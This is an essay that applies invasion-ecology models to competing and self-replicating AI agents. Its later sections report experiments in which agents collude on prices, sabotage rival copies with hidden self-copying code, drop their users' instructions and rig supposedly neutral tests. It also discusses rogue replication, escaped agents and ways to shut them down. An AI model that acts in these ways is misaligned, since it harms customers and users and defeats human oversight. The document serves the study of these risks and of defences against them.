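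Suppose a few newcomers arrive where the resident is at its carrying capacity. N₁ is then close to 0 and N₂ equals K₂, so the newcomers' growth rate per member is r₁(1 − α₁₂K₂/K₁). Their numbers rise if

K₁ > α₁₂K₂

By the same reasoning, a few surviving residents can recover among established newcomers if K₂ > α₂₁K₁. The table shows the outcomes when both carrying capacities are 1,000.

| α₁₂ | α₂₁ | Can a few newcomers increase? | Can a few residents recover? | Result |
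|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | About 690 newcomers and 517 residents |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | Yes | No | 1,000 newcomers and no residents |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | No | Yes | No newcomers and 1,000 residents |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | No | No | The species with a large enough head start eliminates the other |

At coexistence, both growth rates are zero, so N₁ + 0.6N₂ = 1,000 and 0.7N₁ + N₂ = 1,000. The newcomer's population is then N₁ = (1,000 − 600)/(1 − 0.6 × 0.7), or about 690. The residents survive in this case, but they lose almost half their numbers.

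The newcomer's early growth is the same whether α₂₁ is 0.7 or 1.2, because it depends only on how much the residents harm the newcomer. Its early success therefore doesn't show whether the residents will survive.

Elimination can also be very slow. If r₂ is 0.5 a year and α₂₁ is 1.2, the last residents decline by about 10% a year, and a population of 100 takes 46 years to shrink to one. If α₂₁ is 1.02, they decline by about 1% a year, and the same fall takes 460 years.

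### The species that needs least

The α terms describe how much two species harm each other but not why. In the 1970s and 1980s the American ecologist David Tilman worked out an explanation for species that share one scarce resource, such as nitrogen in soil. Each species uses up the resource until only enough is left to replace the members it loses. This level is the species' R*, and the species with the lowest R* wins because it keeps the resource too scarce for the others.

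Suppose a species grows at the rate gR/(R + h) when the resource is at level R. Here g is its top speed, and h is the level at which it grows half that fast. If it loses a share m of its members in the same time, gains and losses balance at

R* = hm/(g − m)

A resident with g = 1, h = 10 and m = 0.2 has an R* of 2.5, and a newcomer with g = 0.6, h = 4 and m = 0.2 has an R* of 2. Residents alone leave the resource at 2.5, which is enough for the newcomer to multiply. As the newcomer multiplies, the resource falls towards 2, where the residents die faster than they reproduce. The newcomer displaces the residents even though the residents grow much faster when the resource is plentiful.

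Tilman tested this idea in 1977 with two microscopic algae that need phosphate and silicate. *Asterionella* can live on less phosphate, and *Cyclotella* on less silicate. *Asterionella* took over when phosphate was scarce, and *Cyclotella* did when silicate was scarce. Between these extremes, each species was limited by a different nutrient and both persisted. The lowest-R* rule therefore holds for a single limiting resource in steady conditions, and meadows and lakes rarely have either.

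### Why predators cause more extinctions

Mark Davis argued in 2003 that introduced predators and diseases had caused many extinctions, but that very few could be traced to introduced competitors. In 2008 Sax and Gaines, in *Species Invasions and Extinction*, checked this pattern against the International Union for Conservation of Nature's list of extinct species. Of the 204 extinct land vertebrates with a recorded cause, predation was the only cause for 69 and one of several for 85. Competition was one of several causes for 18 and never the only one.

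Sax and Gaines counted human hunting, parasites and infectious disease as predation, but the pattern held when they included only animals that eat other animals. Of the 100 extinctions to which introduced species had contributed, 98 involved predation and 18 involved competition, so at most two involved competition without predation.

The same contrast appears in New Zealand, which has lost 38 of its 91 native land birds but only 3 of its more than 2,000 native plants. On oceanic islands generally, the number of plant species has roughly doubled, because foreign plants have established and few native ones have died out. Foreign plants rarely eliminate each other either. Of the 183 that have established on Lord Howe Island, between Australia and New Zealand, only 4 have since disappeared.

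Extinction records are less reliable than these counts suggest, because biologists have seldom observed a species' whole decline. Gurevitch and Padilla (2004), in *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?*, argued that much of the evidence that introduced species cause extinctions was anecdotal or speculative. Settlers cleared forests, hunted and brought rats at about the same time, so it is hard to say what caused a particular bird species to go extinct.

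Later assessments still assign introduced species a large role in extinctions. The IPBES *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) reports that they contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions and were the only driver in 16%. Ninety percent of the extinctions attributed mainly to them happened on islands. Blackburn and colleagues (2019) compared introduced species with natives that had become unusually abundant, and found that introduced species had contributed to 33% of animal extinctions and 25% of plant extinctions, while the natives had contributed to fewer than 5% of either. These figures may be lower than the IPBES figure because many extinctions have no recorded cause.

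Competition is nevertheless a common kind of harm. According to IPBES's *Biological invasions on islands*, it accounts for 24% of the documented ways in which invasive species harm native ones, compared with 18% for predation. So competitors often reduce native populations, but predators are much more likely to eliminate them.

A resident has two protections against a competitor that it lacks against a predator. As its numbers fall, its members compete less with each other, so the survivors do better unless the newcomer's competitive effect on them (α₂₁) is large. It may also find places where the newcomer does badly. A predator such as a rat that lives mainly on seeds and insects can keep eating a bird's eggs as the bird becomes rare, because it doesn't depend on the bird for food.

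### Local losses and slow extinctions

Counts of global extinctions miss the loss of local populations. Ricciardi (2004), replying to Gurevitch and Padilla, pointed out that a typical species has hundreds of genetically distinct populations and can lose many of them without appearing in the statistics. Green Network Asia's *The Threat of Invasive Alien Species* quotes Aníbal Pauchard, a co-chair of the IPBES assessment, as saying that at least 218 invasive species have caused more than 1,200 local extinctions. These figures cover every kind of harm, so they do not show how many of the losses came from competition.

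The other reply is that competition may need more time. An island's native plants could already be declining toward extinctions that will take centuries, which ecologists call an extinction debt. In the example with α₂₁ at 1.02, a botanist who surveyed the residents for thirty years would see a modest decline and no extinction.

Sax and Gaines tested whether islands are filling up with plant species. Oceanic islands had an average of 7 established foreign plant species for every 100 native ones in 1860, 31 in 1900, 70 in 1960 and 107 in 2000, with no clear sign of levelling off. If the trend continues, there will be about 150 for every 100 by 2060.

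This record is consistent with three possibilities. The islands may have room for many more species, so that native and introduced species both persist. They may be getting harder for new species to enter, which rising imports of foreign plants could hide. Or they may already hold more species than they can support, in which case many natives will eventually go extinct. Sax and Gaines could not determine which is correct, because nobody knows how many foreign species people brought to each island or how long extinction by competition takes.

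### Residents that did lose

Some introduced species clearly displace residents. The house gecko, an Asian lizard that now lives on many Pacific islands, has replaced the smaller mourning gecko on buildings, where both hunt insects around lamps. In 1996 Kenneth Petren and Ted Case reported experiments in which house geckos left so little food that mourning geckos lost body condition, laid fewer eggs and survived less well. Mourning geckos had little effect on house geckos. This result is close to Tilman's rule, but it also shows the rule's limits, because mourning geckos persist in forests away from the lights.

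Newcomers can displace earlier newcomers too. Zebra mussels and quagga mussels both come from eastern Europe, and quaggas usually reach a lake or river later. In 2019 the ecologist David Strayer and colleagues compared 67 long-term records from Europe and North America and found that the arrival of quaggas usually led to a rapid, large decline in zebra mussels. Quaggas spend less energy at rest and can grow on less food, so Tilman's rule would predict that they win.

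Other displacements involve more than competition. The harlequin ladybird, which people released in Europe to control aphids, eats the same prey as native ladybirds and also eats their eggs and larvae. In the five years after the harlequin arrived, the native two-spot ladybird declined by 44% in Britain and 30% in Belgium.

Grey squirrels are better than red ones at living on acorns, and they also carry a pox virus that rarely harms them but usually kills red squirrels. In 2006 Steven Rushton and colleagues estimated that red squirrels declined 17 to 25 times faster where grey squirrels carried the virus. Disease therefore caused much of the decline, but a map of the two species would show only that one competitor replaced another.

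### Booms and busts

Some introduced species become extremely common and then decline without being controlled. Canadian waterweed choked British canals and rivers in the mid-nineteenth century and later declined to ordinary numbers. Land managers sometimes cite such cases as a reason to wait before intervening.

Strayer and colleagues examined this idea in 2017 and found that few researchers had defined a bust or tested for one properly. A common method was to compare the highest count on record with the lowest count after it. In tests on simulated data, this method greatly overstated how often populations crash and how far they fall.

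If a population's yearly count varies at random between 50 and 150 for twenty years, with no trend, the highest count will average about 145. If that peak comes halfway through, the lowest of the ten later counts will average about 59. The method would compare these two counts and report a crash of nearly 60%.

The 2019 comparison of mussels was a better test because all of its records covered more than ten years. Mussel numbers usually rose quickly in the first year or two. After that, Strayer and colleagues found little evidence of a long-term decline in zebra and quagga mussels combined. Zebra mussels often crashed, but quaggas replaced them.

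A similar mistake is possible with AI models. Use of one model may collapse within months of a better one's release while the total number of agents in use keeps growing. A chart of the old model's use would show a bust, although its users had only switched to the new one.

### Agents against agents

Companies that sell the services of AI agents compete in a way that resembles Tilman's rule, with price in place of the scarce resource. If one company's agent can answer a customer's question for 20 cents and another's can do it for 12, the second company can charge 13 cents and still make a profit, while the first loses money at that price. But the first company's owner may choose to cover the losses for years, whereas a grass short of nitrogen has no equivalent support.

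Agents can also stop competing on price, at their customers' expense. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same, so competition should have pushed prices down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings.

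In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite a program on a shared server in a different programming language, so they could not all succeed. None of them knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour contests for each model.

In every model's runs, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their code as a rival's. Some of this code copied itself.

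The outcome depended strongly on the model. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, one of the newest models, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Agents that made peace often removed their malicious code, apologised and asked for a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a daemon is a program that runs in the background).

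More capable agents were not consistently more peaceful. Those running Mythos models often locked the others out first and negotiated afterwards. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their own users' instructions. The agent that favoured Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win.

This resembles the last row of the competition table, in which each side harms the other so much that only one can remain, but the equations have no term for an agent closing its rival's account or for a truce. Anthropic designed the tasks to clash, and all the agents were Claude models, so the experiment does not show how often such fights happen in ordinary use. The researchers based it on behaviour they had seen in real deployments.

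Copies of one model also tend to compete for the same resources at the same time. When Anthropic asked agents to run jobs on a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with requests. In one run they submitted 2.4 million, of which the system accepted 117. In ecological terms, these agents have identical niches, so each harms the others as much as it harms itself.

AI agents can sometimes divide the work instead of displacing one another. Anthropic let 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws and talk on a shared forum, and some came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. When the agents ran on Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, only 12 of which matched flaws found by agents working separately. This suggests the two methods overlap little, though part of the difference arose because the separate agents were told to look only in each project's core code.

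### Trading programs

Financial markets have had competing programs for decades, and some economists study these markets as ecosystems. In the late 1990s, J. Doyne Farmer proposed that a trading strategy is like a species and the money invested in it is like the population size. A profitable strategy attracts money and grows, while a losing one shrinks. This direct link between profit and growth makes the analogy fit trading strategies better than most AI agents.

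Maarten Scholl, Anisoara Calinescu and Farmer developed the idea in 2021 in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*. Their simulated market has three kinds of trader. Value investors buy shares that look cheap for what the company is worth, trend followers buy rising shares, and noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to value or price trends. The return on each strategy depended on how much money was in it and in the other two.

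Ecologists use a table that records how growth in one species changes the growth of each other species. A study of a simulated market applied this table to three investment strategies. Two strategies compete if they reduce each other's returns, and they resemble predator and prey if one gains while the other loses. When the simulated market was at its most efficient, putting more money into any one strategy raised the returns of the other two. Strategies that seem to be rivals may therefore depend on one another.

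Displacement was slow in this market because luck made it hard to tell which program was better. Suppose one program beats another by an average of 2 percentage points a year, but the yearly gap has a standard deviation of about 10 points. After T years the uncertainty in the average gap is 10/√T points, so it takes about a hundred years for the gap to be twice as large as the uncertainty. Investors may reasonably keep their money in the worse program for decades.

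Crowding acts much faster. In August 2007 many funds that traded shares by computer lost heavily within a few days, though the market as a whole moved little. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested that one large fund had quickly sold its holdings, which pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds also held. They could not confirm this because the funds kept their positions secret. If the explanation is right, a thousand copies of one AI trading agent would mainly endanger each other and anyone who held the same shares.

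### Call-centre workers

The competition that most people worry about is for work, and call centres are one of the first places to look for displacement. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), from the workforce-tracking company Revelio Labs, puts the number of call-centre workers worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The last eight quarterly readings were the only ones of 70 since 2009 to be lower than a year earlier, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

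The decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, which does not prove that chatbots caused it. Revelio Labs also found that in middle-income countries, call-centre employment rose in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, but has since stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing. A general slowdown in office hiring would not produce this split, though some other change specific to call centres might. One large call-centre operator, TP, aims to save €150 to 170 million a year through AI and other cost-cutting, and the head of another, TaskUs, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

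Under the competition equations, residents would pass through a 5.3% fall whether they eventually settled at half their old numbers or disappeared.

Fortune (2026) reported in May that offshore call-centre jobs were still growing, and some economists expect cheaper service to increase demand for it. For example, an early AI feature that translated eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, sees a similar effect in call centres, where better translation makes it easier to hire people in other countries. The later figures from Revelio Labs are less encouraging for middle-income countries, though employment can grow in some places while it falls worldwide.

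Demand has to grow a lot to protect jobs. If AI takes over a share a of all calls, people will handle as many as before only if the total number of calls grows by a/(1 − a). The total must grow by 43% if AI takes 30% of calls, and by 150% if it takes 60%.

The kind of demand that grows also matters. In the example where the newcomer eliminates the resident, doubling both carrying capacities doesn't save the resident, because its survival depends on their ratio. If only the resident's capacity rises, from 1,000 to 1,300, both persist, with about 786 newcomers and 357 residents. More calls of the kind that AI handles well would therefore do little for call-centre workers, who need growth in the calls that still go to a person, such as those from angry or confused customers.

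Call-centre workers, unlike mourning geckos, can change occupation. Revelio Labs found that 10.8% of those who moved went into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. A headcount doesn't measure these pay cuts, because the workers still have jobs.

### What the equations leave out

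In a call centre, a manager decides how many workers and AI agents to employ, but geckos increase their numbers by reproducing. The manager compares the costs of workers and agents and the quality of their work, and may keep people because customers prefer them, a contract forbids layoffs, or a law requires a human to make certain decisions. Property rights and laws also determine who may use a server or a bank account, and a court can order a thief to give an account back, whereas plants get whatever light they can reach.

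The coefficient α can also be negative, which means that one side helps the other. If each newcomer made room for a fifth of a resident (α₂₁ = −0.2) while α₁₂ stayed at 0.6, there would be about 1,071 residents, more than there would be without the newcomers. An AI agent that finds customers for a repair shop might have this effect on mechanics. Plants and their pollinators also help each other, but people and agents can set the terms by contract and change them within a month.

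These differences mostly make elimination less likely, but the ability to attack makes it more likely. Sax and Gaines found that competition alone rarely causes extinctions, but that finding concerns species that take each other's food, light or space. It is weak evidence that an agent that can also steal passwords or shut down a rival's programs won't eliminate its rivals, because such an agent is closer to the predators and diseases behind most of the extinctions on their list.

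Grey squirrels are a better guide than foreign plants to agents that can remove their rivals directly. An agent that can only offer its service at a lower price is limited to competition, but one with administrator rights on its rival's server can remove the rival within hours, however well the rival does its job.

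## How are invasions stopped, and would the same methods work on AI agents?

In 1999 the black-striped mussel, a Caribbean species, turned up in Cullen Bay, a 12.5-hectare marina in Darwin, Australia, where it had probably arrived less than six months earlier. Officials quickly closed the bay and treated it with bleach and copper sulphate, and ten years later the mussel had not come back. Few invasions end this way, because people usually find a newcomer late, when it already covers a wide area. They then have to choose between hunting down every individual and paying indefinitely to keep its numbers low.

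### Prevention and eradication

Keeping a species out is usually the cheapest method. Canada in 2006 and the United States in 2008 began requiring ocean-going ships to flush their ballast tanks with seawater before entering the Great Lakes, which kills most freshwater organisms in the tanks. In 2022 Anthony Ricciardi and Hugh MacIsaac reported that the rate at which new species appeared in the lakes had since fallen by about 85%. The true fall may be smaller, because some species may have arrived without being noticed yet.

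Once a plant has arrived, the chance of removing it depends mostly on how much ground it covers. The standard evidence is a 2002 study by Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn of 53 infestations of 18 weed species that Californian officials had fought over 28 years. According to a summary by EPPO, the plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, officials almost always eradicated infestations smaller than 1 hectare. They eradicated about 30% of those between 1 and 100 hectares, and about 25% of those between 100 and 1,000. Rejmánek and Pitcairn thought success very unlikely above 1,000 hectares on any realistic budget.

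The cost also grows as the invader spreads over a larger area. In data from eradication projects of very different sizes, the cost per hectare fell by only about 10% with each doubling of the area, so the total cost rose by about 80%. The table applies this to a weed that covers 1 hectare when it arrives and doubles its area every 3.7 years, as Sahara mustard did.

| Years since arrival | Area (hectares) | Cost of eradication, compared with year 0 | Californian infestations of this size that officials eradicated |
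|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Nearly all |
| 18 | 30 | 18 times | About 30% |
| 30 | 300 | 130 times | About 25% |
| 43 | 3,000 | 890 times | Success very unlikely |

Most of the work of eradicating a weed is searching for it. *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions* separates the net area, which workers treat, from the gross area, which they have to survey on every visit. A hundred shrubs scattered over 500 hectares may take a day to kill, but someone has to walk the 500 hectares again each year until no seed in the soil can still sprout. If workers find and kill 90% of the plants in each search, three searches reduce 1,000 plants to about one, which can restart the infestation. Eradication can work above 1,000 hectares if the weed is easy to see, matures slowly and has short-lived seeds.

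A later dataset covers 136 eradication campaigns against 75 species of invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. Researchers tested whether success was linked to factors including reaction time, the extent of the infestation and whether the campaign was on an island (EPPO, *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, 2012). Only the extent had a significant link. A fast response therefore seems to help mainly because it catches the species before it has spread far.

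Mammals are easier to eradicate on islands, because the sea keeps replacements out. By 2009 people had removed rodents from at least 330 islands, goats from 128 and cats from 74, according to *Tallying eradications in Australia*. The largest of these projects removed 79,000 goats from Santiago, a 58,465-hectare island in the Galápagos. In 2022 Dena Spatz and colleagues counted 1,550 attempts to remove introduced vertebrates from 998 islands and put the success rate at 88%. Plants are much harder to eradicate. Only 4 of 30 plant eradication projects in the Galápagos succeeded, all against small infestations.

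Even complete removal of a species is temporary if it can return. *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand* therefore ranks the ability to prevent re-entry above infestation size and seed lifespan.

### Suppression and biological control

When managers can't eradicate a species, they can hold it at a low level, as the American programme against the spongy moth tries to do. The sea lamprey, a parasitic fish, devastated the trout fisheries of the Great Lakes in the mid-twentieth century. Since 1958 crews have poisoned its larvae in the streams where it breeds, and its numbers have fallen by about 90%. The treatments have to continue indefinitely. When crews missed many of them during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, lamprey numbers rose again.

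Biological control means bringing in a natural enemy from the pest's home range. The enemy breeds and searches for the pest by itself, so the cost does not rise with the area. The best-known success of this method was in Australia, where prickly pear cactus covered some 24 million hectares by 1925. Officials released an Argentine moth in 1926, and its caterpillars destroyed most of the cactus within about seven years.

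The average result is more modest. Matthew Cock and colleagues counted 6,158 introductions of insects against insect pests up to 2010. About a third of them established, and about 10% controlled the pest satisfactorily. Results against weeds are better. Mark Schwarzländer and colleagues reported in 2018 that about two thirds of the weeds targeted this way came under at least some control.

Some of the failures became invasions themselves. Australians released cane toads to eat the beetles in sugar cane, but the toads did little to the beetles and spread. On Pacific islands, people released a predatory snail to control the giant African snail, and the predator ate dozens of native snail species to extinction. The cactus moth later reached Florida, where it attacks native prickly pears.

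A pest can also adapt to its new enemy. When Australia released the myxoma virus against rabbits in 1950, the first strain killed over 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, milder strains had replaced it because rabbits that lived longer passed on more virus. The rabbits had also begun to evolve resistance.

### Limiting and pacing AI agents

A quarantine service tries to reduce the number of arrivals, and an AI developer can do the same at the source. If copies share their weaknesses, as copies of one model largely do, the number of separate occasions on which agents could get loose matters more than the number of copies. A developer would therefore reduce the risk more by giving fewer kinds of agent unsupervised internet access, and by running fewer tests with the safeguards off, than by halving the number of copies in each test. It can also offer a model to a few customers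 first and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but it can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights.

The closest AI counterpart to early detection is a log of agents' actions, which a developer can search within hours. OpenAI found and closed one message board, but its agents then built another, so finding a problem early does not guarantee that it stays fixed.

Crawley and Tanaka add a method, population pacing, for agents that might have a critical population size. A laboratory raises the number of agents in steps, measures at each step how well the group can do the tasks needed to add members, and keeps the number in use below the estimated critical size. Crawley and Tanaka propose this alongside the slower growth in model ability that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for.

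The measurements would be expensive. Suppose the break-even success rate is 20% and a group of 400 agents succeeds 18% of the time. A laboratory would need about 1,500 attempts to be reasonably sure that the true rate is below 20%. If each attempt takes an hour, that is about 600,000 agent-hours for a single group size. A large laboratory could afford this, but it would have to repeat the work for every new generation of model, because more capable agents can break even in smaller groups. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, raising the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 12% cuts the critical size from 463 to 244, so a deployment of 400 would be safe before the upgrade but not after it.

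Pacing could also fail if agents from different companies work together, because the threshold applies to the whole group. If four companies each ran 400 agents and the agents cooperated, the group would number 1,600 even though every company had kept to its limit. A company that holds back may also lose business to one that doesn't, so pacing probably needs a rule that binds them all. Crawley and Tanaka ask laboratories to make their results available for oversight, which would at least let outsiders check.

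Their other proposal, ecological red teaming, tests whether a population of agents can grow. Red teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Most existing tests keep the number of agents fixed, but an ecological test would let it change and would measure how many new agents the captured computers can support and how quickly defenders shut agents down.

Such a test has to run for several generations, because testing only the first can badly underestimate what the models can do. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that small models in Anthropic's study left notes for later copies. The first generation completed the setup task 45% of the time, and the best later generation completed it 84% of the time.

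A test of how AI agents spread also needs realistic targets and defenders. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic's own testing software had launched the agents, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. These objections are fair against any estimate of how fast such agents would spread, but weaker against the study's narrower finding that a model can carry out the steps in order. Unrealistically weak defences lead a test to overstate the risk, while using unrealistically few agents leads it to understate the risk.

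The most serious risk is that a control method escapes while it is being tested. In 1995 Australian scientists were testing a second rabbit virus on Wardang Island, off South Australia, when it spread to the mainland, probably carried by flies. It killed millions of rabbits before the government had decided whether to use it. The attack on Hugging Face also began in a test that was supposed to be closed.

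### Turning off a model

Every step that an agent takes with a closed model passes through the provider's computers. The provider can cancel a key, close an account or withdraw the whole model, and every agent that relies on it stops, without anyone having to find where its files are. Foresters have no such control over England's grey squirrels, which don't depend on a single source of food.

The size of the leading models protects this arrangement. Some may have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to Nolan. At one byte each, 5 trillion parameters would fill the memory of about 1,250 of the cheap television boxes that Anthropic tested, so a stolen copy could run only on a large installation that someone would have to pay for and maintain.

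But a provider has to notice the agents and decide to act. OpenAI stopped its test on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut off access. Withdrawing a whole model also cuts off everyone who uses it for ordinary work, so the provider has a strong reason to wait. If it closes only the suspicious accounts, it may miss some, and the agents it does cut off can switch to a competitor unless providers warn one another.

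None of this works for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, because the developer has no connection to those copies. A platform such as Hugging Face can delete the file, which would stop a worm that downloads the weights again on each machine. Zhou and Freeman point out that a worm could instead carry the weights with it. Deleting the file would not stop that worm, just as closing a garden centre does not remove a plant that has already escaped.

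With no switch to turn off, defenders are back to searching for copies. The gross area they must search is every machine that could hold one, and a search that misses a few doesn't gain much time. If defenders remove 99.9% of a million copies and the remaining thousand double every three days, there will be a million again after a month.

Defenders could also release AI agents of their own onto the internet. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, suggests that people may need these as a kind of white blood cell against hostile agents. This is biological control, and someone tried it in August 2003 with a conventional computer worm called Welchia. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw as the harmful Blaster worm, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw. It also sent out so many probes that it clogged networks, including the US Navy's. Biologists now test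 a candidate insect on many native plants before they release it, and a defensive agent would need similar tests. It would be safer still if it worked only on machines whose owners had agreed to it, but those machines are probably better protected already.

### Could a self-sustaining population be shut down?

Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, the group that tested whether models could hack and replicate, told The Guardian that soon "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* presents his view alongside that of security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and thinks a company with even medium monitoring would fare much better. The two are mostly talking about different computers, and a population of AI agents would not need to get into well-run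 companies if enough badly run computers were available elsewhere.

METR's 2024 report *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue AI agents, though no model at the time could do most of what such a population would require. In one of its examples, agents that captured 5% of the market in business e-mail scams would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR's staff disagreed about how much the scenario mattered, partly because a model able to do all this might be dangerous sooner in other ways, for example inside the company that built it.

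Money would buy far more computing power than hijacked devices could supply. At $2 an hour for a high-end GPU, $200 million would rent about 11,000 of them for a year. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports from Anthropic's study that Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them television boxes, had about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 chips.

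Controls on who can buy or rent chips would therefore limit a population more than cleaning up television boxes. In an online debate among AI safety researchers, one side argued that agents would become easier to detect as they multiplied, and that governments could stop them from paying for computing power even if they couldn't stop the crimes that raised the money. The other side replied that agents could always get some chips, because so many are untracked and so many sellers ask few questions. But it also expected agents to be shut out of most of the supply, and to lose more ground as governments and manufacturers handled newer chips with more care. The two sides roughly agreed on how large a population could become, but disagreed about whether anyone could eradicate it or only suppress it.

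Small models on household devices have weak points too. Stanciuc reports that copying one takes a day or more and requires large transfers between devices that don't normally communicate. An internet provider could notice these transfers and quarantine the customer. Watkins, an expert consulted by Live Science, made a similar point about large models, whose files run to hundreds of gigabytes. An agent that copies only its instructions and rents its model would not produce such traffic, but the model's provider can cut off its access.

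How well quarantine works depends on how many internet providers take part, just as a land manager's weed control depends on whether the neighbours control their weeds. If a population doubles every three days, providers would have to disconnect infected devices within about four days on average to shrink it. If providers serving half of all devices disconnected infected ones immediately and the rest did nothing, the population would still double every six days.

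The best precedent for a population that nobody could eradicate is Conficker, a computer worm that began to spread in November 2008. It exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched a month earlier, and it infected millions of computers. Each copy looked for instructions at a list of web addresses that changed every day. In early 2009 a group of companies and researchers began to register those addresses before the worm's creators could use them. The creators abandoned the worm, but in 2015 Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten reported that nearly a million machines still carried it after six years, and that national centres for cleaning up infected computers had made no visible difference.

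The Conficker worm is evidence for both sides, because nobody eradicated it but defenders stopped its creators from using it. An AI population would be easier to notice on cheap devices, because running a language model would make them very slow, whereas Conficker took up almost none of a computer's capacity. But once owners had closed the way it got in, an AI worm like the one Guan and colleagues tested might look for another, which Conficker could not do.

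Anthropic's October 2026 advice on self-replicating AI models allowed that defenses might fail. It said people should harden their systems but also "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay" (ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026).

Hardening changes the habitat, so it doesn't require anyone to find the agents, but against an adaptable agent it has to be broad. Suppose an agent can exploit ten kinds of weakness, each present on 10% of machines independently of the others. It can get into 65% of machines. If owners everywhere fix one weakness, it can still get into 61%, and if they fix five, 41%. A worm that relied on only one of those weaknesses would be stopped once owners everywhere fixed it.

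Some fixes cover many devices at once. Since April 2024, Britain has banned the sale of connected devices with easily guessed default passwords, the weakness that let Mirai spread. The ban doesn't apply to the boxes and cameras people had already bought, which will stay plugged in until they break.
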